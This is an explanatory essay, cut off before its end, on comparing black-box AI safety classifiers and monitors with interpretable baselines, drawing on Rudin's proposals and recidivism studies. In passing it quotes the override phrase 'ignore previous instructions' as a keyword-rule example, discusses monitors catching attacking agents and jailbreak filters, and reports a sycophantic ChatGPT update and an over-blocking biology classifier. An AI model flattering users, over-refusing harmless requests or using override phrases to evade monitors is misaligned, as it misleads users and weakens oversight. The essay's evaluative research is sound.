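# Interpretable baselines for AI safety classifiers: should black-box detectors be reported against simple, readable models?

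## Safety classifiers, interpretable models and how they are compared

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an answer or an action as acceptable or harmful. AI companies use these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents, as protection beyond what the chatbot learned in training about refusing. Most are large neural networks, and nobody can follow step by step how such a network gets from a message to a label. Machine-learning researchers have long disagreed about whether to trust a model like that before comparing it with one that people can read. For this comparison, researchers train a readable model, called an interpretable baseline, on the same task as the neural network and score it on the same test.

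### Four kinds of model

A user might ask Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, to explain blood-test results. Classifiers check this and every other request to the Fable models, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. When a classifier flags a request as risky biology, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. In the weeks after the launch, this happened to many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately started with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, because a single missed request could be catastrophic. It also reports that a retrained version cut biology-related switches by about 85%.

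A guard model is a safety classifier that developers build by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides a guard model's work into judging whether a user's request is unsafe and judging whether an answer is unsafe given the request. gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum writes a policy and gives it to the model along with a post, and the model returns a verdict with written reasoning.

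A monitor watches a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal states. For example, a coding agent that scans a network for open ports may be helping an administrator or an attacker, and a monitor has to determine which, preferably while the agent is still working. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor uses the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for every token (a word or piece of a word). It needs little extra computation because the first model produces the activations anyway.

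A reward model gives an answer a score instead of a verdict, and developers use the scores to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or some automatic check has marked one as the better. In the standard formulation, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use in *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models, the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

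p(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score well above "brown". What goes into the scores can strongly affect how the model behaves. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely reasons.

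### Interpretable, simple, explained

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A neural network that anyone can download is still a black box in the first sense. An interpretable model is one whose own computation a person can follow from input to output.

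Deciding whether a given model is interpretable is harder than it sounds. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several meanings of the term. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Lipton doubts that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, deserve as a class their reputation for being readable. A linear model with a huge number of terms, or a rule list that goes on for pages, can be harder to understand than a small neural network.

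Simplicity is a separate property. A simple model is small and cheap to run, whether or not anyone can follow it.

Adding an explanation afterwards does not make a black box interpretable. The explanation is usually a second model that approximates the outputs of the first. Rudin points out that the approximation has to be wrong somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. Even a second model that matched every output could be using different features. For example, a guard model might flag prompts that contain disguised requests for malware, while the second model flags long prompts. The two will agree if the prompts with disguised requests happen to be the long ones.

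gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and OpenAI offers this text to developers as a way to see how the model reaches its decision. Because the reasoning comes first, it may well shape the verdict. But developers can't follow the computation that produced the text, or tell from the text alone whether the verdict depended on it, so the model is still a black box for the purpose of comparison.

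### Baselines, from the most readable to the least

The most readable baseline gives every input the same answer, flagging either everything or nothing. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) calls this a trivial predictor and treats its score as the minimum that any real model should beat.

The keyword rule comes next, e.g. flag every prompt that contains "ignore previous instructions". Anybody can see why it flagged a prompt, but can also get around it by choosing other words. A cut-off on a single measurement is about as readable. The measurement could be the prompt's length or its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. In *SoK*, a survey of defenses against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) find perplexity filters useful only against attacks that append unreadable strings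 of characters.

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. A point score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin presents a point score, learned by an algorithm, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for an age between 18 and 24, and minus one point for an age of 40 or over. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, to whom no other items apply, scores 2 points, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 73.1%. Prompts don't come with ready-made items like age and prior arrests, so someone has to construct them before such a model can classify prompts.

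The word-frequency classifier avoids that work by using the words themselves. It counts each word or letter sequence in a text and scales the count down if the item is common across all texts (TF-IDF weighting). It then multiplies each scaled count by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. For any one prompt, a person can list the words that pushed the total over the threshold, but nobody can hold the full table of weights in mind, because it may have tens of thousands of rows. In Lipton's terms, the classifier is decomposable but hardly simulatable.

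A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are a language model's activations. This baseline causes the most confusion because it is small, linear and takes almost no compute to run, yet it is not interpretable. Decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret one by one, and activations fail that requirement. If a word-frequency classifier gives "malware" a weight of 2.1, a person knows what the weight applies to. If a probe gives the same weight to activation number 1,733, the weight applies to a number that another black box computed from the prompt, and that number usually has no meaning anyone could state. A linear probe can still be a very good baseline for a large monitor, as long as nobody counts it as the readable alternative.

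### The scores

Most classifiers output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. The detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but cannot reduce them. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare harmful items are.

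In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 are attacks. A classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve flagged prompts are harmless, because there are 999 harmless prompts for each attack. Accuracy would hide this problem, since the classifier is right on about 99.0% of prompts, while allowing every prompt would be right on about 99.9%.

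The share of harmful content varies in practice. In the real-world Taiwanese data used in *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for Taiwan, 7.2% of the items were unsafe. At that rate, the invented classifier would have a precision of about 87%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's newer defense against jailbreaks flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while the previous generation refused 0.38%. That is 500 flags per million prompts for the newer defense, counting both correct and mistaken ones.

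Because the two error rates trade off, a fair way to compare classifiers is to fix one rate and compare the other. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation recordings. At that setting, their activation monitor detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, and a text monitor detected 72.7%. They had chosen difficult harmless recordings, so the 5% figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

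F1 combines precision and detection rate into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The invented classifier has an F1 of about 0.15, but on a test with 1,000 attacks and only 1,000 harmless prompts, it would raise 10 false alarms and get an F1 of 0.94. F1 can also be high for a classifier that flags everything. If a share π of the test items is harmful, such a classifier has a detection rate of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies this to R-Judge, an agent-safety benchmark whose 571 records are 52.7% unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, which beats five real models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.702, though it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the safe records.

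F1 also depends on which labels count as unsafe. The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a "controversial" label that counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, and the report's averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. A fair comparison would also use the better of two such modes for the baseline on each benchmark.

AUROC (often just AUC) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still have the 8% precision above. Including more easy items raises it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a model for in vitro fertilization whose reported AUC was inflated by the many obvious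 cases in the sample.

### What a baseline is for

If a baseline such as a word-frequency classifier does as well as a guard model on the prompts a company actually receives, the company can deploy it and know why it blocked each prompt. This possibility motivates Rudin's proposal that organizations introducing black boxes should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A weaker baseline may still be useful in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute decides the clear cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm for a larger reasoning model to review, and the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe uses a linear probe as its first stage.

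A baseline can also measure how hard the task is. Guessing gets 50% on a reward-model test with two answers per prompt, and 25% on RewardBench 2, which has four, so a score of 60% is worth much more on the second. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* puts the idea into a formula for the share of a neural network's gain that a simple baseline recovers:

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (neural network − trivial predictor)

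Suppose a trivial predictor scores 50%, a word-count model scores 86% and a neural network scores 90%. The word-count model improves on the trivial predictor by 36 points and the network improves on it by 40, so the baseline's strength is 36/40, or 0.9. Someone who saw only the network's 90% would think it had done something difficult, when counting words achieves most of the same improvement.

The third use is to show that a model can pass a test by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is unrelated to the harm itself. Even very crude baselines can show this. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer-service tasks, and for some of these the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

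*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a subtler case in LinuxArena, which contains recordings of AI agents, some attacking and some working honestly. A classifier based on words alone told them apart with an AUROC of 0.934 in environments that it hadn't seen in training. In a smaller set of 70 attacks and 200 honest runs, the number of actions alone reached 0.947. A monitor could therefore do well on these recordings without recognizing an attack. The monitor under test may not have worked that way. Among recordings of similar length, its scores still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for length, which is some evidence that it used more than length. The paper claims only that the two collections are easy to tell apart, which seems right.

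These uses call for different baselines. Always giving the same answer revealed a flaw in how R-Judge is scored, though nobody would deploy a classifier that does this. A linear probe may be well worth deploying, but its high score does little to help find a shortcut, because nobody can see what the probe's inputs stand for.

In an in-distribution test, researchers randomly split one dataset into training and test parts. Such tests tend to miss shortcuts because both parts contain the same accidental patterns from how the data was collected. An out-of-distribution test uses data from sources or of kinds that were absent from training. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes without long prompts and then tested them on long ones.

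## Rudin's proposal to require interpretable alternatives

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who has built interpretable models for hospitals, courts and power companies. Her paper against explaining black boxes first circulated in 2018 and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Most of it criticizes current practice, but in one short section she considers two rules that policymakers could impose.

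### The ban and the reporting rule

Rudin's stronger proposal is a ban under which, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies could then sell black boxes only for tasks that no transparent model can do as well, and selling one for other tasks might count as false advertising. Since a company can't charge for each prediction of a model that anyone can copy, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a ban might drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

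The weaker rule would require organizations that introduce black boxes to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods". They could still deploy whatever they liked, but a buyer or regulator could see how much accuracy the black box adds and decide whether it is worth having. Rudin also expects the rule to change what companies do, because they would have to try interpretable methods to report a score, and a careless attempt would invite criticism.

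She offers both as possibilities and leaves the details open, including how close two scores must be to count as equal and who chooses the test data. The ban depends on whether a good enough interpretable model exists. Finding one would settle the question, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The reporting rule avoids this problem because it requires only scores that somebody has obtained. However, it leaves the organization to build the interpretable model that it hopes to beat. Rudin describes the effect of this incentive on academic papers in an appendix. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so authors leave out accurate baselines or put little effort into tuning them. A company that sells a guard model has at least as much reason to do the same.

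Her later position is closer to the ban. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recommend interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions. They exempt tasks where the model is always right, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

### Her reasons

Rudin's main claim is that people are wrong to assume a readable model must be less accurate. She criticizes a well-known chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because its axes have no units and it wasn't drawn from data. She also describes her own work on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team made bigger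 gains by interpreting the results, which helped them find and fix errors in the data. An ordinary benchmark can't measure this benefit of interpretation because its data stay the same.

Rudin argues that explaining a black box is no substitute for using an interpretable model. Explanations are sometimes wrong, and even correct ones can be uninformative. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a neural network relied on. Rudin shows two maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. They show which part of the image the network used but not how it used it.

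Explanations can also make mistakes harder to find, because a developer has two models to debug. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned a shortcut. It used the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and identifies the type of x-ray machine. She thinks an interpretable model would have exposed this, though she grants that an explanation of the black box might have too.

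Another reason is that models with fewer inputs leave less room for error when people type in the data by hand. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a model with five inputs. This matters a great deal in court, but it hardly applies to safety classifiers because they read the prompt directly.

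Rudin regards commercial secrecy as the obstacle that only policy can remove. A company that charges for predictions could lose its income if customers had a free model of equal quality, and it often doesn't suffer the consequences of its errors. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders couldn't find out why because the model was proprietary.

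Companies sometimes answer that secrecy stops people from gaming the model. Rudin replies that gaming is not much of a problem if the model is well designed. If people can raise their credit scores only by becoming more creditworthy, publishing the formula does good. Her reply assumes that people can't change the inputs without changing what the model is supposed to measure. This assumption fails for prompts, because an attacker who knows the weights of a word-frequency classifier can make the same request in different words. That is a good reason to keep the weights of a deployed safety classifier secret, but it is not an argument against the reporting rule, which requires a company to publish the baseline's accuracy, not the baseline itself.

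### The Rashomon-set argument

Rudin's argument that accurate interpretable models are likely to exist starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

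To make this precise, let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the loss of a model f, for example the share of items that it gets wrong, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within ε of that minimum:

R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If the best model gets 10% of items wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that gets at most 11% wrong. L can stand for the loss on the training data or the expected loss on new data, but researchers can measure only the loss on data they have.

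Rudin argues informally that a finite dataset doesn't determine one best model, so the Rashomon set (the models with close to the best accuracy) may be large. If it is large and its members make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to simpler functions. Those simpler functions would also be accurate, and one of them may be interpretable.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into theorems. They compare a complex class F₂ with a simpler class F₁ inside it. For example, F₂ could be all linear models, and F₁ could be the point scores, which have only a few weights, all whole numbers. One theorem assumes that at least one simple model belongs to the Rashomon set of the complex class, measured on new data. Both classes are finite, the loss lies between 0 and b, and there are n training items. Then, with a probability of at least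 1 − α,

training loss of the best simple model ≤ L(f₂*) + ε + b × √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

where f₂* is the best complex model. With 10,000 items, the error rate as the loss (so b = 1) and α = 1%, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. If ε is one point, the best simple model's training error is at most 2.5 points above the lowest error that any complex model could achieve on new data. And because F₁ is small, its training errors are a fairly good guide to its errors on new data.

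This is useful to someone who already believes that a good simple model exists. A skeptic will object to that assumption, which nobody can check because it concerns data nobody has yet.

Semenova and colleagues calculate how likely the assumption is to hold in an invented case where the simple class is a random draw from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a draw of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes a draw of 5,156. The example is artificial, as they say, because nobody chooses simple models at random. Short rule lists could all resemble each other and be far from the good models.

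Their theorem about training loss replaces luck with two other assumptions. The first is closeness: for every model in the Rashomon set, there is a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ. The other is smoothness, which means that two models at distance δ can differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K. It is easy to see how these work together. Some simple model f₁ lies within δ of the best complex model f*, so

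L(f₁) ≤ L(f*) + Kδ

and if Kδ is no larger than ε, f₁ is in the Rashomon set. A bigger set contains more such models. Semenova and colleagues count how many balls of radius δ fit into the set without overlapping. Each ball contains a simple model, so if 40 balls fit, there are at least 40 accurate simple models to choose from.

The argument here depends largely on how closely a simple model can match the black box. For tables of data, a close match is often plausible. Rudin and colleagues point out that a boosted tree model, which adds up the votes of many small decision trees, is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallower trees can approximate deeper ones. A close match is much less obvious for text. "Ignore the user and follow the system prompt" and "Ignore the system prompt and follow the user" contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same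 score. On such pairs, it can't closely match a neural network that tells them apart. Whether this matters depends on how often a dataset contains such pairs, and finding that out requires inspecting the dataset.

### Why noise should enlarge the set

Suppose that each label in a dataset has a probability ρ of being flipped at random. A model with an error rate of e on the correct labels then has this error rate on the noisy ones:

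e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ

With ρ = 20%, the error rate of a model with 10% errors rises to 26%, and that of a model with 14% errors rises to 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. If ε is 3 points and the 10% model is the best in its class, the noise brings the 14% model into the Rashomon set. In general, noise multiplies every gap by 1 − 2ρ, so more models come within ε of the best one.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another route, which depends on how analysts behave. Noise raises the variance of the loss, from 0.09 to 0.19 for the 10% model, which makes training results a worse guide to test results. An analyst who notices this problem on held-out data will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models tends to be good.

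Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this argument on real datasets. When they added label noise to four datasets, the tree depth that worked best on held-out data decreased. In 14 datasets, the share of good trees fell as they allowed deeper trees. They also added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these, which used tabular data.

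In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) distinguishes noisy problems, where the outcome is partly random given the inputs, from problems where the inputs determine the label. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years is an example of the first, and recognizing a chair in a photo is an example of the second. She puts computer vision and language in the second group and says that very complex neural networks now dominate both.

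Safety classification doesn't fit neatly into either group. Some requests are ambiguous, since the same question about a poison could come from a novelist or a murderer, and no classifier that has only the text can distinguish the two. But some of the noise in safety datasets probably comes from annotators' mistakes. In the arithmetic above, such mistakes make two models that are 4 points apart look only 2.4 points apart. So if a word-frequency classifier ties with a guard model on badly labeled data, the guard model may still be better.

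A Rashomon set can also be large without noise if the classes are far apart. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost every method does well. The same would happen with a safety dataset whose attacks look nothing like its harmless prompts. A tie between classifiers on such a dataset would mostly reflect how easy the dataset is to classify.

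### What the argument does not prove

According to the Rashomon-set argument, accurate simple models exist if certain conditions hold. Most of these conditions are hard to verify, so the argument doesn't prove that such a model exists for any given task. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues themselves note that it is easy to construct a task with a tiny Rashomon set, for example by generating the labels from a complicated function without any randomness.

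The theorems also don't guarantee that a simple model is interpretable. In them, a simple class is one that is smaller or less flexible, so a linear probe could qualify even if a person couldn't read it. Even if a good interpretable model exists, finding it may be computationally hard.

Rudin's original wording is suitably careful. She says that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models, and that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. Her experience is some evidence, but it comes mainly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data are mostly tables with meaningful columns.

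The theory does offer an easy way to guess where an interpretable model might perform well. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several very different algorithms score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and searching for an interpretable model is worthwhile. If a guard model beats everything else by ten points, the prospects seem worse. Either way, somebody has to train and test an interpretable model to find out. The reporting rule requires this test, which I think makes the rule easier to defend than the theory behind it.

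### Breiman's dilemma

Breiman himself drew a different conclusion from his work. He described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he named after Occam, and wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction.

Breiman had spent years as a consultant before returning to academia. In the 1970s he tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. His team used linear regression with some added terms, and the project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms. He regretted that he couldn't try again with later tools. In a more successful project, he built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds. It used 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on known chemistry and reached 95% accuracy.

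Rudin answers that Breiman was comparing complex models with the wrong simple ones. Breiman had in mind linear models and trees built by CART, an algorithm he and others published in 1984. CART adds one split at a time and never goes back to fix a bad one. Modern algorithms search for the best tree as a whole. In their survey of interpretable machine learning, Rudin and colleagues compare the two approaches on a standard test dataset called Monk 2. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.4%, while a newer algorithm produced one with 9 leaves and an accuracy of 73.2%. Someone who had tried only CART would have blamed the lower score on decision trees in general.

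Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, raised a version of this objection in a comment on Breiman's paper. He said his interpretable models did as well as his complex ones, and Breiman called this an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data. I find her answer convincing for tabular data, but given her own account of where neural networks dominate, Breiman's dilemma still applies to language, at least until somebody shows otherwise on a particular task.

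### Which models count as interpretable?

Lipton's doubts about the word "interpretability" are a problem for any rule that uses it. His test of simulatability allows a person "reasonable" time to work through a model, and he admits that "reasonable" is subjective. It is also unclear what the person has to work through, because a decision tree can be enormous while the path to any one prediction is short. A company could call such a tree readable or unreadable, depending on which answer made its black box look better.

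Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition and wants each field to set its own. She adds that researchers have never agreed on a single measure of accuracy either, and they manage. In practice, the definition becomes part of the training objective:

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

C determines how much accuracy to give up for readability. If the penalty counts the rules in a rule list and C is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

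The benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's categories to sort its models by whether a person can simulate them, decompose them or inspect the mathematics from input to output. It enforces simulatability by limiting the models' structure. So it is possible to fix a definition before running the comparison. The limits are still a matter of judgment, and a regulator would have to specify them, for example as no more than ten rules. A word-frequency classifier would exceed any limit of that kind, so the choice of definition could decide whether there is a baseline to report for safety classifiers.

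### Is tested accuracy enough?

Some philosophers of medicine accept that certain models are readable but doubt that this matters much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked, and they still can't say for certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, which clinical trials eventually showed was false. On this view, if careful testing is enough to justify using a drug, it should be enough for a model too, and choosing a less accurate model because people can read it may lead to more deaths.

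The best reply is that a model can do well on a test by learning a pattern that makes it unsafe to use. In hospital records that Rich Caruana and colleagues studied, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on such records learns to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. It will do well on further records from the same hospitals, but it will endanger these patients if a hospital uses it to decide who can go home. Someone who can read the model might notice the problem before patients are harmed.

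In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman takes a position between these, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. By that standard, many safety classifiers would need more scrutiny than a diagnostic aid, because they block requests without anyone reviewing the decision first.

The argument from tested accuracy isn't really an argument against Rudin's rules, because the ban applies only where the interpretable model is equally accurate, and the reporting rule doesn't require anyone to give up accuracy. People who trust test results should also want to see them for the interpretable alternatives.

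### Do readable models help people catch errors?

Rudin's case for troubleshooting assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how the model worked and others couldn't, but the models made identical predictions. Participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at guessing what it would predict. However, seeing the model's workings made people worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

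This is a problem for anyone who recommends readable models so that users can catch errors. Rudin and colleagues partly answer it in their survey by saying that interpretable models don't create trust but only "permit a decision of trust". The experiments also had members of the public judge one prediction at a time, whereas in the New York project, power engineers commented on the models and helped the team find problems in the dataset. That use is probably more promising, but the project had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

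A company should therefore test whether its moderators spot a word-frequency safety classifier's mistakes when they can see its weights, rather than assume that they will. The result matters if the company uses the baseline to find shortcuts, because a word like "portable" can stay near the top of a list of weights for a long time before anyone asks why it is there. The reporting rule doesn't depend on the result, because nobody has to read a model to compare two accuracy figures.

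## Recidivism and credit scoring

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and lenders use credit scores to estimate whether a customer will repay. On both tasks, researchers have compared the accuracy of readable models with that of more complicated or secret ones, which is the kind of comparison Rudin's reporting rule requires.

### COMPAS and a short rule list

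The company Equivant owns COMPAS and keeps its formula secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents have been to prison and whether their friends take illegal drugs. The software scores their risk from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998.

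In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published the records of people who had received a COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to test CORELS, an algorithm that learns rule lists. This is the list it typically found:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
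- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS starts with about 122 possible conditions and builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest penalized error that any continuation could reach. If a finished list has already done better, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When no unfinished lists remain, the best finished list is provably the best possible on the training data. The penalty in this experiment was 0.005 per rule, so with about 6,217 training records, an extra rule had to correct about 31 predictions to be worth including.

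The rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy over ten test sets, and COMPAS averaged 66.0% when medium and high scores were counted as predictions of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two points from one test set to another, so the two are tied. Both are rather weak predictors. About 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge, so a model that always predicts "no" would be 54% accurate.

### Two features, and 400 people online

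Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a still simpler comparison in 2018, using the same Florida data. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to predict which of 1,000 defendants would reoffend. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, so 20 people judged each defendant. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 20 was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A second group, who also learned the defendant's race, did about as well.

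Dressel and Farid also trained logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that it was 66.6% accurate with seven features, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A version with only two features, age and the number of previous convictions, performed almost identically to COMPAS.

The experiment with people drew a lot of criticism. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues object that the participants had an unfair advantage because they saw only facts known to predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick these out of a thick file, and because they learned after every answer whether they had been right. COMPAS also beat the average individual participant by a statistically significant margin.

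Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64% for participants, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. On three other datasets, people did worse than the algorithms. For example, when predicting whether the Florida defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime, participants who got no feedback were right in 60% of cases, while COMPAS and the logistic regression both reached 89%. But only 11% of these defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, so predicting that nobody will be also gets 89%.

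These results weaken the claim that untrained people can replace a risk score, but not the case for readable models, because logistic regression did at least as well as COMPAS in both tests.

*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) provides the most relevant evidence against simple models. It examines calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk go on to reoffend. Calibration matters to a judge choosing between jail, supervision and release, since each choice may call for a different threshold. Given the same seven features, logistic regression and boosted trees were both much better calibrated than the participants' votes. The boosted trees looked slightly better than the logistic regression, which is a small but real advantage for the black box.

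### Was COMPAS the right comparison?

The contrast between 137 questions and three rules makes the tie look more impressive than it is. Holsinger and colleagues point out that COMPAS collects many facts about changeable circumstances, such as work or drug use, but few of these count toward the risk score. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The tie is therefore good evidence that courts needn't pay for a secret formula, but much weaker evidence on whether complicated models predict better than simple ones.

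The comparison also favored the rule list, because CORELS learned from nine-tenths of the Florida records before each test, whereas COMPAS was already more than ten years old when Broward County collected them. A fairer test compares the rule list with a complicated model trained on the same records. Angelino and colleagues did this and found that their rule lists were about as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

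Another problem is that the label records whether the police caught and charged someone, not whether the person committed a crime. Dressel and Farid mention that police arrest Black people for drug offenses at nearly four times the rate for white people. Differences like this can affect both the label and the count of prior offenses, so two models can be equally accurate on the records and share the same bias.

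Both models produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones. Black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6), and readers can see from the rule list why this would raise their predicted risk. When Angelino and colleagues included race as a possible input to CORELS, none of the best lists used it.

### Scorecards at Fair, Isaac

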